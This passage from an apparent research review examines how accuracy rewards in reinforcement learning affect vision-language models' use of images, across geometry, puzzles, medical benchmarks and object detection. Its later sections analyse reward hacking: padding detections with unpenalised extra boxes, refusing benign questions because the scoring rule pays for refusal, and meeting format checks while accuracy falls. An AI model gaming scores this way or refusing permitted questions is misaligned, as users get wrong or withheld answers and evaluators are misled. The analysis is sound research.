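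That run is also hard to reconcile with a critical window. It had the penalty from the first step and still developed the shortcut, whereas adding the same penalty just before the rise prevented it. Each penalty condition had only one run, so chance may explain part of the difference. Xu presents the work as a case study of one model and does not claim that the same timing holds for other model sizes or families.

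### Does longer reasoning crowd out the image?

Accuracy rewards often make a model write longer reasoning after the image. As the reasoning grows, the model's own words make up more of its context. Two studies from 2025 argue that this leads models to use the image less.

In *More Thinking, Less Seeing?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) compared eight reasoning models with the Qwen2.5-VL models they were built on. At both 3B and 7B, all the reasoning models did worse on five benchmarks that test perception and hallucination (describing things that are not in the image). On four of these benchmarks, the original models did best, followed by models trained only with reinforcement learning, then models given supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning.

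On Liu and colleagues' own 1,000-question benchmark, models with longer responses tended to answer perception questions less accurately. The four 7B models trained only by reinforcement learning averaged 62.0% on these questions, with responses of about 120 tokens. The two that had supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning averaged 57.5%, with responses of about 175 tokens. But these models also differ in their training data and methods, and Liu and colleagues call their conclusions about training observational.

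Liu and colleagues ran a better test by varying the length of the reasoning within a single model. They computed the average difference in internal activity between long and short responses, then added a multiple of that difference to the model's activity as it wrote. As the reasoning got longer, accuracy usually rose and then fell. Mathematical questions benefited from longer reasoning than perception questions did. Removing the reasoning entirely lowered accuracy on both kinds of question, so shorter reasoning is not always better for vision.

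In *More Thought, Less Accuracy?*, Tian, Zou and colleagues (2025) interrupted three reasoning models at commas, full stops and line breaks and asked for an immediate answer. On MMStar and HallusionBench, which rely heavily on vision, accuracy peaked partway through the reasoning and had fallen by more than two points by the end.

They also had GPT-5 sort the errors of one of these models, Vision-R1. Perception errors made up 55% and logical errors 33%. In 32% of the perception errors, or about 18% of all errors, the model had given the right answer at an earlier stopping point. This figure tends to overstate how often reasoning led the model astray, because it includes errors where the model was right at only one of several stopping points. It also leaves out the questions that the model got right only by continuing. The drop of about two points accounts for both, so it is a better estimate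 of the net harm from the extra reasoning.

Both papers point to attention as the mechanism. Attention weights determine how much each earlier token contributes when the model computes the next one, and the share going to image tokens falls as the response gets longer. Some of that fall occurs simply because the response adds tokens. If the model attended equally to every token, a 256-token image would get 85% of the attention after a 44-token question, and 32% after another 500 tokens of reasoning.

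Tian and colleagues provide more direct evidence that late access to the image makes a small difference. When they inserted the image again at four places in the reasoning, final accuracy rose by about 1.5 points on average. Prompting the model with sentences such as "I need to see the image" helped less.

Long reasoning probably doesn't explain the losses on coordinate plots, at least if the 32-token limit in the related coordinate tests also applied to named points. Accuracy rewards also don't always lengthen responses, and they didn't in Zhou and colleagues' instruction-tuned 2B model.

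### Gains on visual puzzles

Long training can also improve performance on visual tasks. In *BabyVision*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) collected 388 questions about visual skills that children develop early, such as spotting a difference or following a line through a tangle. Adults answered 94.1% correctly. The researchers then trained Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking with GRPO on 1,400 similar puzzles, rewarding answers that a language model judged equivalent to the reference.

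| Type of puzzle | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telling fine details apart | 12.7% | 19.4% | +6.7 |
| Following lines and paths | 10.8% | 9.6% | −1.2 |
| Spatial perception | 15.0% | 20.9% | +5.9 |
| Recognizing patterns | 15.0% | 20.9% | +5.9 |
| All | 13.1% | 17.9% | +4.8 |

The overall gain is about 19 more correct answers. An unpaired 95% interval would run from about −0.3 to +9.9 points, although a paired one would probably be narrower. There was only one training run and no blind control, so some of the improvement may not have come from the images.

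Chen and colleagues suggest that line-following did not improve because it is hard to put into words, and reinforcement learning mainly encourages longer, more structured reasoning in text. Within that category, accuracy fell from 20.0% to 15.0% on mazes and from 12.3% to 3.5% on connecting lines, but rose from 5.6% to 13.9% on metro maps. These groups are very small, and the drop on connecting lines is fewer than two questions out of 19.

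### Less forgetting than supervised training

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found that reinforcement learning preserves old skills better than supervised fine-tuning when both reach the same performance on a new task. They trained the text model Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and a 7B robot model to pick up a can. As the reinforcement-trained models improved on the new task, their scores on earlier tasks stayed nearly unchanged, whereas supervised fine-tuning lowered them substantially.

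They found that forgetting depends mainly on how far the model moves from its starting point, measured on the new task as

E[KL(π₀ ‖ π)]

where π₀ is the original model, π is the trained one, and the average is over the new task's prompts. In a small network that classified digits as odd or even, a curve based on this quantity explained 96% of the variation in forgetting. In the language models it explained 71%. Reinforcement learning tends to move a model less because it trains on responses the model already writes. When the researchers gave the small network supervised labels chosen to keep this movement as small as possible, it forgot even less than with reinforcement learning.

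This finding is compatible with the losses on coordinate plots, because reinforcement learning can cause less forgetting than supervised training and still cause some. The forgetting was also measured on text benchmarks and other robot movements, not on reading plots. Liu and colleagues' results on perception benchmarks fit both findings. Models trained only by reinforcement learning did worse than the original models but better than models that had supervised fine-tuning first.

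Phan and colleagues are less confident in limiting drift, arguing that a KL penalty computed only on the training task cannot guarantee that unrelated skills survive. The long geometry runs support this concern, because they lost accuracy on named points despite having such a penalty (with a weight of 0.01). But the penalty may have been too weak to keep the model close to its starting point.

### Which conditions separate losses from gains?

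The clearest difference is whether the training questions exercise the skill being tested. The 3B model was trained on geometry problems, which mostly involve finding angles and lengths, and it lost accuracy on the coordinates of named points. The BabyVision model was trained on the same kinds of puzzle it was tested on, and it improved. When Ye and colleagues trained the 7B model on coordinate plots, its pair accuracy on named points rose from 76.8% before training to 94.8% at step 50, and was 95.8% at step 75 and 94.8% at step 100.

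These studies differ in many other ways, but Phan and colleagues come closer to a direct test. They added general data, including perception tasks with their own reward, to the reasoning problems. The 7B model then improved by 2% on the perception task where it had lost 7% without the added data.

Their method also adjusts how much each objective counts during training. It gives objective k a score sₖ, which is higher when the objective's loss is still falling or fluctuating, and then the weight

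λₖ = K·exp(sₖ/T) / Σᵢ exp(sᵢ/T)

where K is the number of objectives. The aim is to stop spending effort on rewards that have levelled off, as the format reward did after about 50 steps. At the default setting of T = 5, the adjustment is mild. Two objectives with scores of 1.0 and 1.8 would get weights of 0.92 and 1.08. The added data therefore probably matters more than the weighting.

The BabyVision run took about 394 training steps (18 passes through 1,400 puzzles in batches of 64), almost exactly as many as the long geometry runs, so the number of steps does not distinguish the cases. Repetition may matter more. At 512 problems per step, the long geometry runs would have gone through their 2,101 training problems about 97 times, compared with 18 times for BabyVision.

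A loss can also occur when the encoder is frozen. The three runs on gray canvases each lost 45 to 51 pairs with frozen encoders, and the video model, whose encoder was also frozen, became less sensitive to frame order.

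## Do the shortcuts differ from one subject to another?

Some shortcuts could earn reward in almost any subject, such as picking the answer option that looks most like the others. Domain-specific shortcuts depend on how people wrote the questions for one subject or dataset, so they earn reward there and fail elsewhere. If "yes" were the usual answer to chest X-ray questions beginning "Is there", a model could learn to answer "yes" to them. Doing so would raise its score on that dataset but lower it on pathology questions where the usual answer was "no".

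Detecting a subject-specific shortcut that works from the text requires a table with a row for each training subject and a column for each test subject. Each cell should give the accuracy with and without the test images. Let T(i, j) be how much training on subject i changes accuracy on subject j when the test images are removed. The shortcut makes T(i, i) large and leaves T(i, j) near zero or negative for the other subjects, whereas better general reasoning from text should raise the whole row. Training without images would show whether a model can learn the shortcut from text alone, and breaking down the results by question type would help locate it. Published experiments fill in only parts of this table.

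### Answer options in mathematics, scattered clues in physics

Xiang and colleagues looked for the source of blind gains by deleting one kind of text at a time from the training questions: background, statements of knowledge, formulas, numbers, answer options or the question clause. In mathematics, the answer options were a visible source, especially for Qwen3-VL-4B on MathVerse and MMK12. In physics, deleting options, numbers or formulas could reduce the gain, but some gain remained after most single deletions. Xiang and colleagues conclude that the shortcuts in physics rely on many weak clues.

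Options may also matter in mathematics because they make a blind guess more likely to earn a reward. With four options, a blind guess is right a quarter of the time, so a group of four such guesses contains both right and wrong answers with probability 1 − (1/4)⁴ − (3/4)⁴, or 0.68. If a guess without options is right 2% of the time, the probability is only 0.08. Deleting the options could therefore reduce the gain simply because the model has less reward to learn from.

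The physics result is also ambiguous, because clues can overlap. The answer options may indicate the rough size of the answer just as well as the numbers in the question do. If so, deleting either the options or the numbers would leave most of the gain intact, even if the model relied heavily on knowing the rough size. Deleting both at once would be a better test.

Scores for separate branches of physics are weak evidence about shortcuts, because some branches have very few problems. When the quantities were in the diagram, Qwen-3.5-9B scored 73.3% on waves and 30.8% on modern physics. The percentages imply 11 correct answers out of 15 and 4 out of 13, with 95% intervals of about 48 to 89% and 13 to 58%. Xiang and colleagues themselves advise caution with the smaller branches.

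### Where a 7B model improves on MathVerse

MathVerse allows a cleaner breakdown because it presents the same problems in several versions with different amounts of text, so the subject stays the same across versions. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on Geometry3K and tested it on four of these versions. The table shows changes from the model before this training, in percentage points.

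| Version of the problem | Normal training, real test images | Blind training, real test images | Normal training, blank test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text dominant | +4.9 | +3.9 | +1.8 |
| Text lite | +1.9 | +0.3 | +2.4 |
| Vision intensive | +0.8 | −0.8 | +1.5 |
| Vision dominant | +1.6 | +1.4 | +0.6 |

The largest gain was on text-dominant questions, where the text carries the most information, and blind training produced four fifths of that gain. After normal training, the model kept 87% of its text-dominant score when the images were blank (52.3% compared with 59.8%), but only 46% of its vision-intensive score.

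However, the text-dominant gain does not look like a pure text shortcut, because most of it disappeared when the images were blank, even though these questions have the fullest text. The percentages are consistent with 788 problems per version, so the gain is 39 more correct answers with real images and 14 more with blank ones. The gains on the other three versions were 6 to 15 answers from a single training run, too few to rank those versions against each other.

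### Three training sets, one test subject

The same researchers also varied the training data, using school geometry, mixed mathematics problems and computer-generated scenes. The next table breaks down their 3B model's average gains, given earlier, by benchmark. Each cell shows the gain from normal training, then from blind training.

| Training set | MathVision | MathVerse | MathVista | We-Math | Average | Blind share |
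|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometry3K | +4.5 / +2.8 | +2.9 / +0.3 | +7.0 / +5.0 | +5.6 / +2.1 | +5.0 / +2.5 | 0.50 |
| MMR1-V0 | +8.0 / +6.1 | +4.4 / +5.2 | +13.6 / +9.8 | +8.0 / +7.1 | +8.5 / +7.1 | 0.83 |
| CLEVR | +4.9 / +3.3 | +1.1 / +0.2 | +6.8 / +6.8 | +1.3 / −0.3 | +3.5 / +2.5 | 0.72 |

The blind share is 0.50 for geometry and 0.83 for mixed mathematics, which suggests that geometry depends much more on its pictures. The contrast is smaller when measured in points. Real training images added 2.5 points on Geometry3K, 1.5 on MMR1-V0 and 1.0 on CLEVR.

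The shares are also sensitive to small errors in the average blind gain. An error of one point would put the share anywhere from 0.43 to 1.00 for CLEVR, from 0.30 to 0.70 for Geometry3K and from 0.71 to 0.95 for MMR1-V0. The amount of training also differed, because Zhang and colleagues went through each dataset 15 times and MMR1-V0 has more than three times as many problems as Geometry3K.

MathVista scores rose by at least five points after blind training on each of the three sets, so all three probably share some benefit, such as practice in reasoning or in stating answers. But all four tests are about mathematics, so the table cannot show whether anything the models learned fails in another subject.

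The blind tests of Ye and colleagues hint more strongly at differences between datasets. Training and testing on gray canvases gained 14.9 points on ViRL39K and 1.4 on Geometry3K. Both gains are entries of the form T(i, i). Testing each model on the other dataset without images would show whether the text skills learned from ViRL39K help outside it.

### How much the benchmarks give away

A model can learn a text shortcut only if the questions contain one. The image-removal audit by Ye and colleagues gives an idea of how much text shortcuts can help on different benchmarks. MMMU consists of exam-style questions from many disciplines, MMVP of two-option questions about visual details, and HallusionBench of yes/no questions designed to expose hallucination. The figures are for the untrained 3B model. Blind retention is again the fraction of the model's advantage over guessing that remains without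 the image.

| Benchmark and format | Questions | With image | Without image | Chance | Blind retention (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU, multiple choice | 988 | 50.6% | 41.3% | 26.3% | 0.62 (0.51 to 0.73) |
| MathVista, multiple choice | 539 | 72.5% | 51.2% | 33.2% | 0.46 (0.35 to 0.56) |
| MathVerse, free-form | 1,755 | 5.5% | 1.9% | 0 | 0.34 (0.24 to 0.46) |
| MathVista, free-form | 460 | 50.4% | 11.5% | 0 | 0.23 (0.17 to 0.29) |
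| MMVP, two options | 300 | 66.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 0.00 (−0.42 to 0.34) |
| MMStar, multiple choice | 1,500 | 55.4% | 26.1% | 26.9% | −0.03 (−0.11 to 0.05) |
| HallusionBench, yes/no | 1,129 | 59.8% | 47.5% | 50.0% | −0.26 (−0.67 to 0.04) |

The model does about equally well on MMMU and MMStar with images. Without them, the two benchmarks are at opposite ends of the comparison, as the model keeps more than half of its advantage on MMMU and none on MMStar. This difference probably reflects how the developers chose the questions more than the questions' subjects, since MMStar's developers removed questions that text-only models could answer.

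Question format makes a large difference too. Within MathVista, retention is twice as high for multiple-choice questions as for free-form ones, and the intervals do not overlap. Two subjects could therefore appear to have different shortcuts only because one uses more multiple-choice questions. (The two MathVista formats also contain different questions, so format may not explain the whole gap.)

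Small sets are again uninformative. The model answered about six of the 62 free-form MMMU questions in this audit correctly with the image and three without, so retention is 0.5, with an interval from 0 to 1. The interval for MMVP is nearly as wide because the model beats guessing by only 16 points with the image.

### Medical images: large gains, little transfer

The most complete table of results by training and test category comes from medicine. In *Med-R1*, Lai, Zhong and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2-VL-2B with GRPO, giving one point for a correct option letter and one for the right format. They used OmniMedVQA, a collection of about 89,000 multiple-choice questions on eight kinds of medical image. They trained a separate model on each kind and tested every model on all eight.

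The untrained model averaged 38.1%. Averaged over the published table, the trained models scored 96.7% on the kind of image they had trained on and 66.1% on the other seven, so about half of the gain carried over. The gap was largest for ultrasound, where models scored 99.9% after training on ultrasound and an average of 51.2% after training on other kinds of image.

The researchers repeated the experiment with five types of question. "Modality recognition" means identifying the kind of image, such as a CT scan or an X-ray. The third column gives the average for the four models trained on the other question types.

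| Type of question | Untrained | Trained on other types | Trained on the same type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modality recognition | 59.9% | 97.9% | 99.5% |
| Other biological attributes | 42.2% | 76.0% | 96.6% |
| Lesion grading | 43.6% | 60.8% | 86.2% |
| Disease diagnosis | 36.5% | 58.0% | 98.3% |
| Anatomy identification | 30.7% | 54.6% | 96.1% |

Training on lesion grading, which does not ask what kind of image it is, raised the 2B model's modality recognition to 97.3%. Lai and colleagues treat scores on untrained categories like this one as evidence of generalization. But untrained Qwen2.5-VL-7B already scored 97.8% on modality, so the task is easy for a somewhat better model. The 2B model may also have been able to recognize the image types before training, and needed only to learn how to give its answer.

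The gains on anatomy and diagnosis questions better fit the definition of a domain-specific shortcut, because most of the improvement requires training on the same type of question. But learning to recognize organs would produce the same pattern. Lai and colleagues did not train or test without images, so their table cannot show whether the model learned a new visual skill or the question writers' habits.

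One result suggests that the dataset is unusually regular. When trained to give only the answer, with no written reasoning, the ultrasound model scored 100.00% on ultrasound questions. If the 80/20 split applied to each kind of image, this 2-billion-parameter model answered about 2,200 test questions without a mistake. This is easier to explain if the test questions closely resemble the training questions in their wording, their images or both.

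Comparing the sizes of the gains across categories is not very informative, because the categories started at different levels. Modality recognition could rise by at most 40 points and anatomy by 69. The test sets also differ in size, from roughly 420 questions on lesion grading to 11,000 on diagnosis.

### Medical models without their images

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Zafar, Murali and Vashist (2026) ran the missing image tests on two other medical models, both public versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B that earlier researchers had trained with accuracy rewards. One was trained on about 23,000 medical questions in text, the other on questions with images from PMC-VQA, a varied medical dataset. The tests used 100 questions from each of four benchmarks. Each cell below gives accuracy with the real image, then with a gray one.

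| Test benchmark | Untrained | Trained on medical text | Trained on PMC-VQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| PMC-VQA | 50% / 29% | 44% / 30% | 57% / 48% |
| PathVQA (pathology) | 62% / 48% | 56% / 52% | 60% / 48% |
| SLAKE (radiology) | 60% / 53% | 62% / 46% | 55% / 45% |
| VQA-RAD (radiology) | 54% / 44% | 63% / 51% | 63% / 44% |

The top right cell is the best evidence so far for a domain-specific shortcut. Training on PMC-VQA raised accuracy on that benchmark by 19 points with gray images, but by only 7 points with real images. On the other three benchmarks, accuracy with gray images fell by an average of 2.7 points, so T(i, i) is large and the rest of the row is close to zero. Training on medical content in general does not explain the 19-point gain, since the model trained on medical text gained only one point on PMC-VQA with gray images.

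With 100 questions, an unpaired 95% interval for the 19-point gain runs from about 6 to 32 points. The interval excludes zero, but the gain is the most striking of several comparisons in the table, so it needs repeating on more questions. There was no blind training run on PMC-VQA, so a model might still need training images to find the shortcut, even though the shortcut works without the image at test.

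A third test condition supports the same conclusion. When the model received a "shuffled" image, its accuracy on PMC-VQA rose from 25% before training to 44% after. However, it is unclear what the model saw. Zafar and colleagues describe a randomly chosen image from the same benchmark. *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?*, a follow-up with the same lead author, describes the original image cut into patches and rearranged, but reports the same average accuracies as the first paper for the same three models.

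The follow-up also tested prompts with no image. The model trained on PMC-VQA averaged 54.8% over the four benchmarks without an image, compared with 58.8% with real images. The untrained model scored 34.5% without an image and 43.5% with a gray one. Training raised accuracy by 20.3 points when the image was absent and by 2.8 points when it was gray. Some of the larger gain may come from the trained model answering questions that the untrained model would not answer without an image.

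Zafar and colleagues conclude more broadly that accuracy rewards improve medical scores but weaken the use of images. The evidence for this is weaker. Average accuracy was 56.5% before training, 56.2% after training on text and 58.8% after training on PMC-VQA, and in the follow-up neither trained model improved significantly in accuracy or on the measures of image use. The text-trained model scored nine points higher on PathVQA with shuffled images than with the right ones, but the uncertainty interval runs from 21 points higher to 5 points lower.

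They also report that shuffling the images changed 48.2% of the untrained model's answers and 39.8% of the PMC-VQA model's. They take the second figure to mean that about 60% of the trained model's answers don't depend on the image at all. But an answer can also stay the same because it is correct for both images. If the question is whether the liver looks normal and both images show a normal liver, a model that uses the images correctly will answer yes both times. Counterfactual pairs avoid this problem because the correct answer always differs between the two images.

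The same problem affects the measure of "hallucinated visual reasoning", which counts responses that describe something in the image but give the same answer after shuffling. These made up 54.5% of responses with a visual description before training and 60.9% after training on PMC-VQA.

Medical questions may offer more text shortcuts than everyday ones, but comparing how far scores drop when the image is changed exaggerates the difference. In the follow-up, replacing an image with a very similar one that had a different correct answer lowered scores by at most 6.5 points on medical benchmarks and by 48 to 61 points on general ones. The medical scores had much less room to fall. On the four medical benchmarks above, the untrained 7B model lost only 13 points when the image was gray. The medical drops may also be small because a model uses the scans but can't distinguish similar ones.

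Medical benchmarks also differ from one another. *OpenMedReason* (2026) reports that blank images lowered accuracy by roughly 25% for all five models tested on its benchmark. Scores for visual perception and for explaining the answer fell by 32 to 76%, while scores for medical knowledge fell by 19 to 26%.

*SIVA-RL* (2026) offers one reason for such differences. Medical questions often combine the image with clinical text, laboratory results or diagnosis labels, so a model can improve by using the non-image information better. For this reason, the paper does not treat its own medical gains as proof of better image use, and it recommends scoring findings that are visible in the image separately from the rest.

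A larger test on chest X-rays also found that different models fail in different ways. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) asked 2,548 yes/no questions and swapped each X-ray for one with the opposite correct answer. One model answered yes regardless of the image, and another changed its answers, but not in line with the correct ones. Four others used the image, but after the swap they still gave the same answer to about half of the questions they had first answered correctly. A medical model that received only the text scored 55.3%, higher than two of the models that received images. The study compared finished models, so it does not show which failures an accuracy reward would cause or fix.

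## When does a model exploit the scoring rule instead of the task?

In the shortcuts described so far, the model reached correct answers and the scoring program rightly accepted them. A model can also exploit a scoring rule that rewards wrong or useless responses. This has happened in object detection, in questions about safety, and in text problems where the reward covered only the format. None of these rewards strictly checked a single final answer, so these cases mainly show what happens when such a check is loose or missing.

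### Object detection: boxes that cost nothing

In open-vocabulary object detection, the prompt lists descriptions of objects, and the model has to draw a labelled box around everything in the picture that matches. Some descriptions match nothing. Shen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B on this task with GRPO, and one reward they tried was mean average precision (mAP), the field's standard test score.

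A box counts as a hit if it has the right label and overlaps a true box closely enough. For each category, the scoring code goes through the boxes in order of confidence, starting with the highest. It tracks precision (the share of boxes so far that are hits) and recall (the share of true objects found so far), then averages precision over the levels of recall. The mAP is the mean of these averages over all categories and ten overlap thresholds.

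The official code skips any category that has no true object. This does little harm on a whole test set, because most categories occur in some picture, and a false box in one picture then counts against the category. But a reward has to score one picture at a time. If the picture contains no swan, the code skips the swan category, and a box labelled "swan" does not lower the reward.

The scoring rule also barely penalizes extra boxes for objects that are present. A normal detector gives each box a confidence, but a language model only writes a list, so Shen and colleagues set every confidence to 1. The code keeps tied boxes in their original order. A box added at the end of the list may match an object that the earlier boxes missed, but it can't lower the precision of the earlier boxes.

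Suppose a picture shows a red car and a blue car, and the prompt asks for red cars, blue cars and green trucks. The model can locate cars perfectly but can't tell their colours. It could guess one colour per car, which gets both right half the time and both wrong otherwise. Or it could label the first car both "red" and "blue", then do the same for the second. The first car is then a correct match for one colour, which gets an average precision of 1, and the second car is correct for the other colour, which gets 0.5.

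| Response | mAP | Boxes written | mAP with length term |
|---|---|---|---|
| One guessed colour per car | 0.50 on average | 2 | 0.50 |
| Both colours on each car | 0.75 | 4 | 0.375 |
| Both colours on each car, plus an invented truck | 0.75 | 5 | 0.30 |

With mAP as the reward, listing everything beats committing to an answer. The final column uses the correction that Shen and colleagues introduced:

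reward = min(1, number of true boxes / number of predicted boxes) × mAP

Writing four boxes for two objects now halves the reward, so committing pays better. The invented truck, which was free before, costs another 0.075.

Researchers had described this weakness before Shen and colleagues ran their experiments. *How to Evaluate the Generalization of Detection?* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) used a similar example of two cars to show that a detector could score 0.50 without understanding colour. (They calculated precision after counting all the boxes, so their figure is lower than 0.75.) Their benchmark, OVDEval, therefore removes overlapping boxes before scoring, whatever their labels. *Evaluating Large-Vocabulary Object Detectors* (2021) describes another way to game average precision, by reordering detections across categories.

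Shen and colleagues compared the rewards on OVDEval and a filtered version of COCO, a standard detection dataset. The AP50 reward uses only the most lenient overlap threshold.

| Reward used in training | COCO mAP | COCO precision | COCO recall | OVDEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Untrained) | 14.2 | 56.1 | 33.8 | 25.5 |
| AP50 | 11.4 | 45.3 | 31.9 | 21.5 |
| mAP | 11.8 | 46.0 | 33.3 | 21.7 |
| mAP with length term | 21.1 | 67.3 | 43.8 | 31.0 |

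Training on mAP lowered the model's mAP on the test. The test prompts asked for all 80 COCO categories in every picture, and the code scored the whole dataset together, so false boxes that had gone unpenalized during training now lowered the score. Precision fell by ten points while recall hardly changed, as expected when a model outputs too many boxes. With the length term, the model improved on every measure compared with before training. It also began to work out which listed objects were present before drawing any boxes.

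The published figures differ somewhat, though both accounts show a change in the same direction. Om AI Lab, the group behind VLM-R1, reports on a project page that the length term raised COCO mAP from 11.4 to 18.8, and gives the final model's precision as 57.6 instead of 67.3. The lab adds that redundant boxes were most common without a KL term, and Shen and colleagues used no KL term in their detection runs.

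*Trials, Errors, and Breakthroughs* (2025), a follow-up from the same project, reports that the average response, excluding those of 3,000 tokens or more, grew from 140 to 241 tokens after training with the mAP reward. The number of excluded responses rose from 281 to 534. Longer output alone is weak evidence of exploitation, because supervised training on the same data also raised the average, to 192 tokens.

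The follow-up also tested a reward that directly penalizes missed objects and false alarms. Training on OVDEval with this reward gave a test mAP of 27.5, barely above the 27.4 from plain average precision. Either the model exploited the loophole much less on those data, or the test, which used only pictures with at most ten objects, did not expose it.

The length term also has weaknesses, since it depends on the number of boxes regardless of which ones are wrong. One extra box halves the reward in a picture with one object, but reduces it by only about a tenth in a picture with ten. A model that misses one object and invents another receives no length penalty.

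### A reward that favours refusal

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, studied a different kind of loophole. They gave Qwen3-VL-2B pictures with questions, and it was supposed to answer the benign questions and refuse the risky ones. After supervised fine-tuning, they trained the model with GRPO, using one of several reward rules.

They call the first rule "outcome-only". It checks the response for phrases such as "I cannot" and pays according to the question's risk label:

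| Question | Response refuses | Response does not refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Risky | +3.0 | −3.0 |
| Benign | −1.5 | +1.5 |
| Ambiguous | +2.0 | +0.5 |

This rule never compares the response with a reference answer, so it is not an accuracy reward. On a benign question, a wrong answer scores as high as a right one. It can score higher, because the rule subtracts 0.01 per word and adds 0.1 for responses longer than five words. A correct 100-word answer scores 0.60, while an empty six-word remark scores 1.54.

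The rewards also favour refusal when the model is unsure. If p is the chance that a question is risky, refusing scores 3p − 1.5(1 − p) on average and answering scores the negative of that, ignoring the small adjustments. Refusing therefore has the higher expected score whenever p is above one third. The training set without ambiguous questions had 415 benign and 234 risky ones, so 36% were risky. A model that refused everything would average +0.12, and one that answered everything would average −0.12. Telling the two kinds apart would raise the average to about 2.0, but where the 2B model can't do that, the rule pushes it towards refusal.

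The second rule makes the refusal payments smaller and adds credit for matching a reference answer:

keyword credit = 3√c

Here c is the share of the reference's words that also appear in the response. This is closer to an accuracy reward, but it still doesn't check whether the answer is correct. If the reference is "The light is green", the response "The light is red" contains three of the four words and earns 2.60 out of 3.

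Yao and colleagues used Qwen3-VL-235B as a judge to label reward hacking in responses to 320 unambiguous test questions. It labeled 42.6% of responses as reward hacking after training with the first rule and 25.5% after training with the second. The 95% interval for the difference is about 10 to 24 points, treating the two sets of responses as separate samples, so chance in the choice of questions is unlikely to explain it. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of keyword matching, because the rewards for refusals also changed.

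Neither figure is an estimate of how often accuracy rewards lead to hacking. The 42.6% shows what a small model learns when almost any response to a benign question earns full marks and refusal pays under uncertainty. The 25.5% is more relevant to answer checking, but it comes from a rule that gives most of its credit for shared vocabulary. (A third rule, which also paid for naming visible objects, did no better than the second.)

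The judge also defines hacking broadly, counting generic answers, unnecessary refusals and responses that are "overly safe but unhelpful", whether or not they raised the reward. Some responses labelled as hacking may be poor answers that the model would have written anyway.

### Did training create the failures?

To separate new failures from old ones, Yao and colleagues introduce the newly rewarded failure rate. It counts only the questions on which the trained model's response earns a higher reward than the supervised model's response did:

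newly rewarded failure rate = P(failure after training | reward after > reward before)

A failure is a response the judge labels as hacking. In several settings, including both rules at 2B, this rate was higher than the overall failure rate. Yao and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning creates failures.

The measure doesn't support that conclusion, because it never checks whether the supervised model had already failed on the same questions. Two invented cases with 100 questions each show the problem:

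| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Failures before training | 40 | 0 |
| Failures after training | the same 40 | 40 |
| Questions with a higher reward after training | 50 | 60 |
| Failures among those questions | 30 | 20 |
| Overall failure rate after training | 40% | 40% |
| Newly rewarded failure rate | 60% | 33% |

In case A, training creates no failures, yet the newly rewarded failure rate is well above the overall rate. The rules above could easily produce this result. For example, if the supervised model refused a benign question in 25 words and the trained model refuses it in eight, the reward rises by 0.17 and the old failure counts as newly rewarded. In case B, every failure is new, but the newly rewarded failure rate is below the overall rate.

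The failure rate among newly rewarded responses is higher than the overall failure rate exactly when failures are more likely than other responses to have gained reward. A higher rate therefore indicates that the rule gives its extra reward to the wrong responses. Yao and colleagues describe the measure in their appendix as a test of whether the reward function concentrates reward on hacking.

Finding new failures requires judging both models' responses to the same questions, then counting how many changed from acceptable to failing and how many changed from failing to acceptable. This is the same paired counting used earlier for accuracy gains. Case A has no changes in either direction, and case B has 40 new failures.

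Yao and colleagues have other evidence that the first rule did harm. Their judge scored the responses from before and after training on a scale of 0 to 10. The average fell by 0.98 points with the first rule and rose by 0.21 with the second. The judge's instructions revealed which response came from the trained model, which could have biased the scores, but that bias would have applied to both rules.

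For text models, too, researchers disagree about whether training creates hacks or only passes on those of the starting model. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) starts from a theoretical case in which training makes all accepted responses more likely by the same factor. Suppose 20% of a model's responses are correct, 5% are wrong but accepted, and 75% are rejected. If training eliminates the rejected responses, 80% are then correct and 20% are wrong but accepted. Hacks become four times as common, even though training never favoured them over correct answers.

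Real training differs from this case because all prompts share the same parameters. Li and colleagues trained a very small transformer on 64 multiplication problems, with a checker that also accepted one wrong answer per problem. Of the probability the model gave to accepted answers, 12.8% was on wrong answers at the start. This share fell to 2.5% when each wrong answer was accepted on only one problem. When the same wrong answer was accepted on all 64, the share ended at 16.0% (standard error 5 points), and it rose much further at a higher learning rate.

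Training makes a wrong answer less likely each time the scoring rule rejects it and more likely each time the rule accepts it. A wrong answer that only one faulty answer key accepts therefore tends to disappear, while a trick that works on every problem can spread. Refusing to answer and listing extra boxes can spread because neither requires knowledge of the particular picture. The experiment used a model with about 100,000 parameters and no images, so it supports this mechanism but doesn't show how strong it is in a vision-language model.

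### Rewarding format alone

Yao and colleagues also trained the 2B model on questions about charts with a reward for format only. The reward rose to 4.7 times its starting value, while accuracy rose to only 1.1 times. These ratios are not directly comparable because they depend on where each score started. An accuracy of 60%, for example, can't grow 4.7-fold. Accuracy gained per unit of reward is a better comparison, and it was 0.172 for the format reward and 0.724 to 0.769 for rewards that checked the answer. Accuracy on charts did not fall, but the model did worse in the judge's comparison of response quality.

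In a small open test bed, an experimenter used the same kind of reward to train Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a text-only model with half a billion parameters, on 100 school mathematics problems from GSM8K. The reward was for putting the answer in tags. The share of responses in the right format rose from 43.8% to 100%, but accuracy fell from 22.8% to 2.5%, and had already dropped to 6.0% by step 20. A reward that gave 70% of its weight to the answer and 30% to the format improved both accuracy and formatting.

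A format reward doesn't directly push accuracy up or down, so its effect on accuracy depends on what else changes in the model's responses. For example, Shao and colleagues found that a format reward raised accuracy in their text experiments. Once every response has the right format, all advantages are zero, so the reward can't reverse any loss of accuracy from earlier in training.

The test bed also compared three parsers for finding the answer in a response. A lenient parser accepted the correct number anywhere in the text, a second took the last number, and a strict one read only the tagged answer. To allow a check on the parsers, a language model identified the intended final answers in 500 responses. The F1 score combines the share of a parser's acceptances that are right with the share of correct answers it finds.

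| Parser | F1 as a measure | Accuracy after training with it as reward |
|---|---|---|
| Correct number anywhere | 0.813 | 46% |
| Last number | 0.938 | 32% |
| Tagged answer only | 0.473 | 48% |
| (Untrained) | – | 46% |

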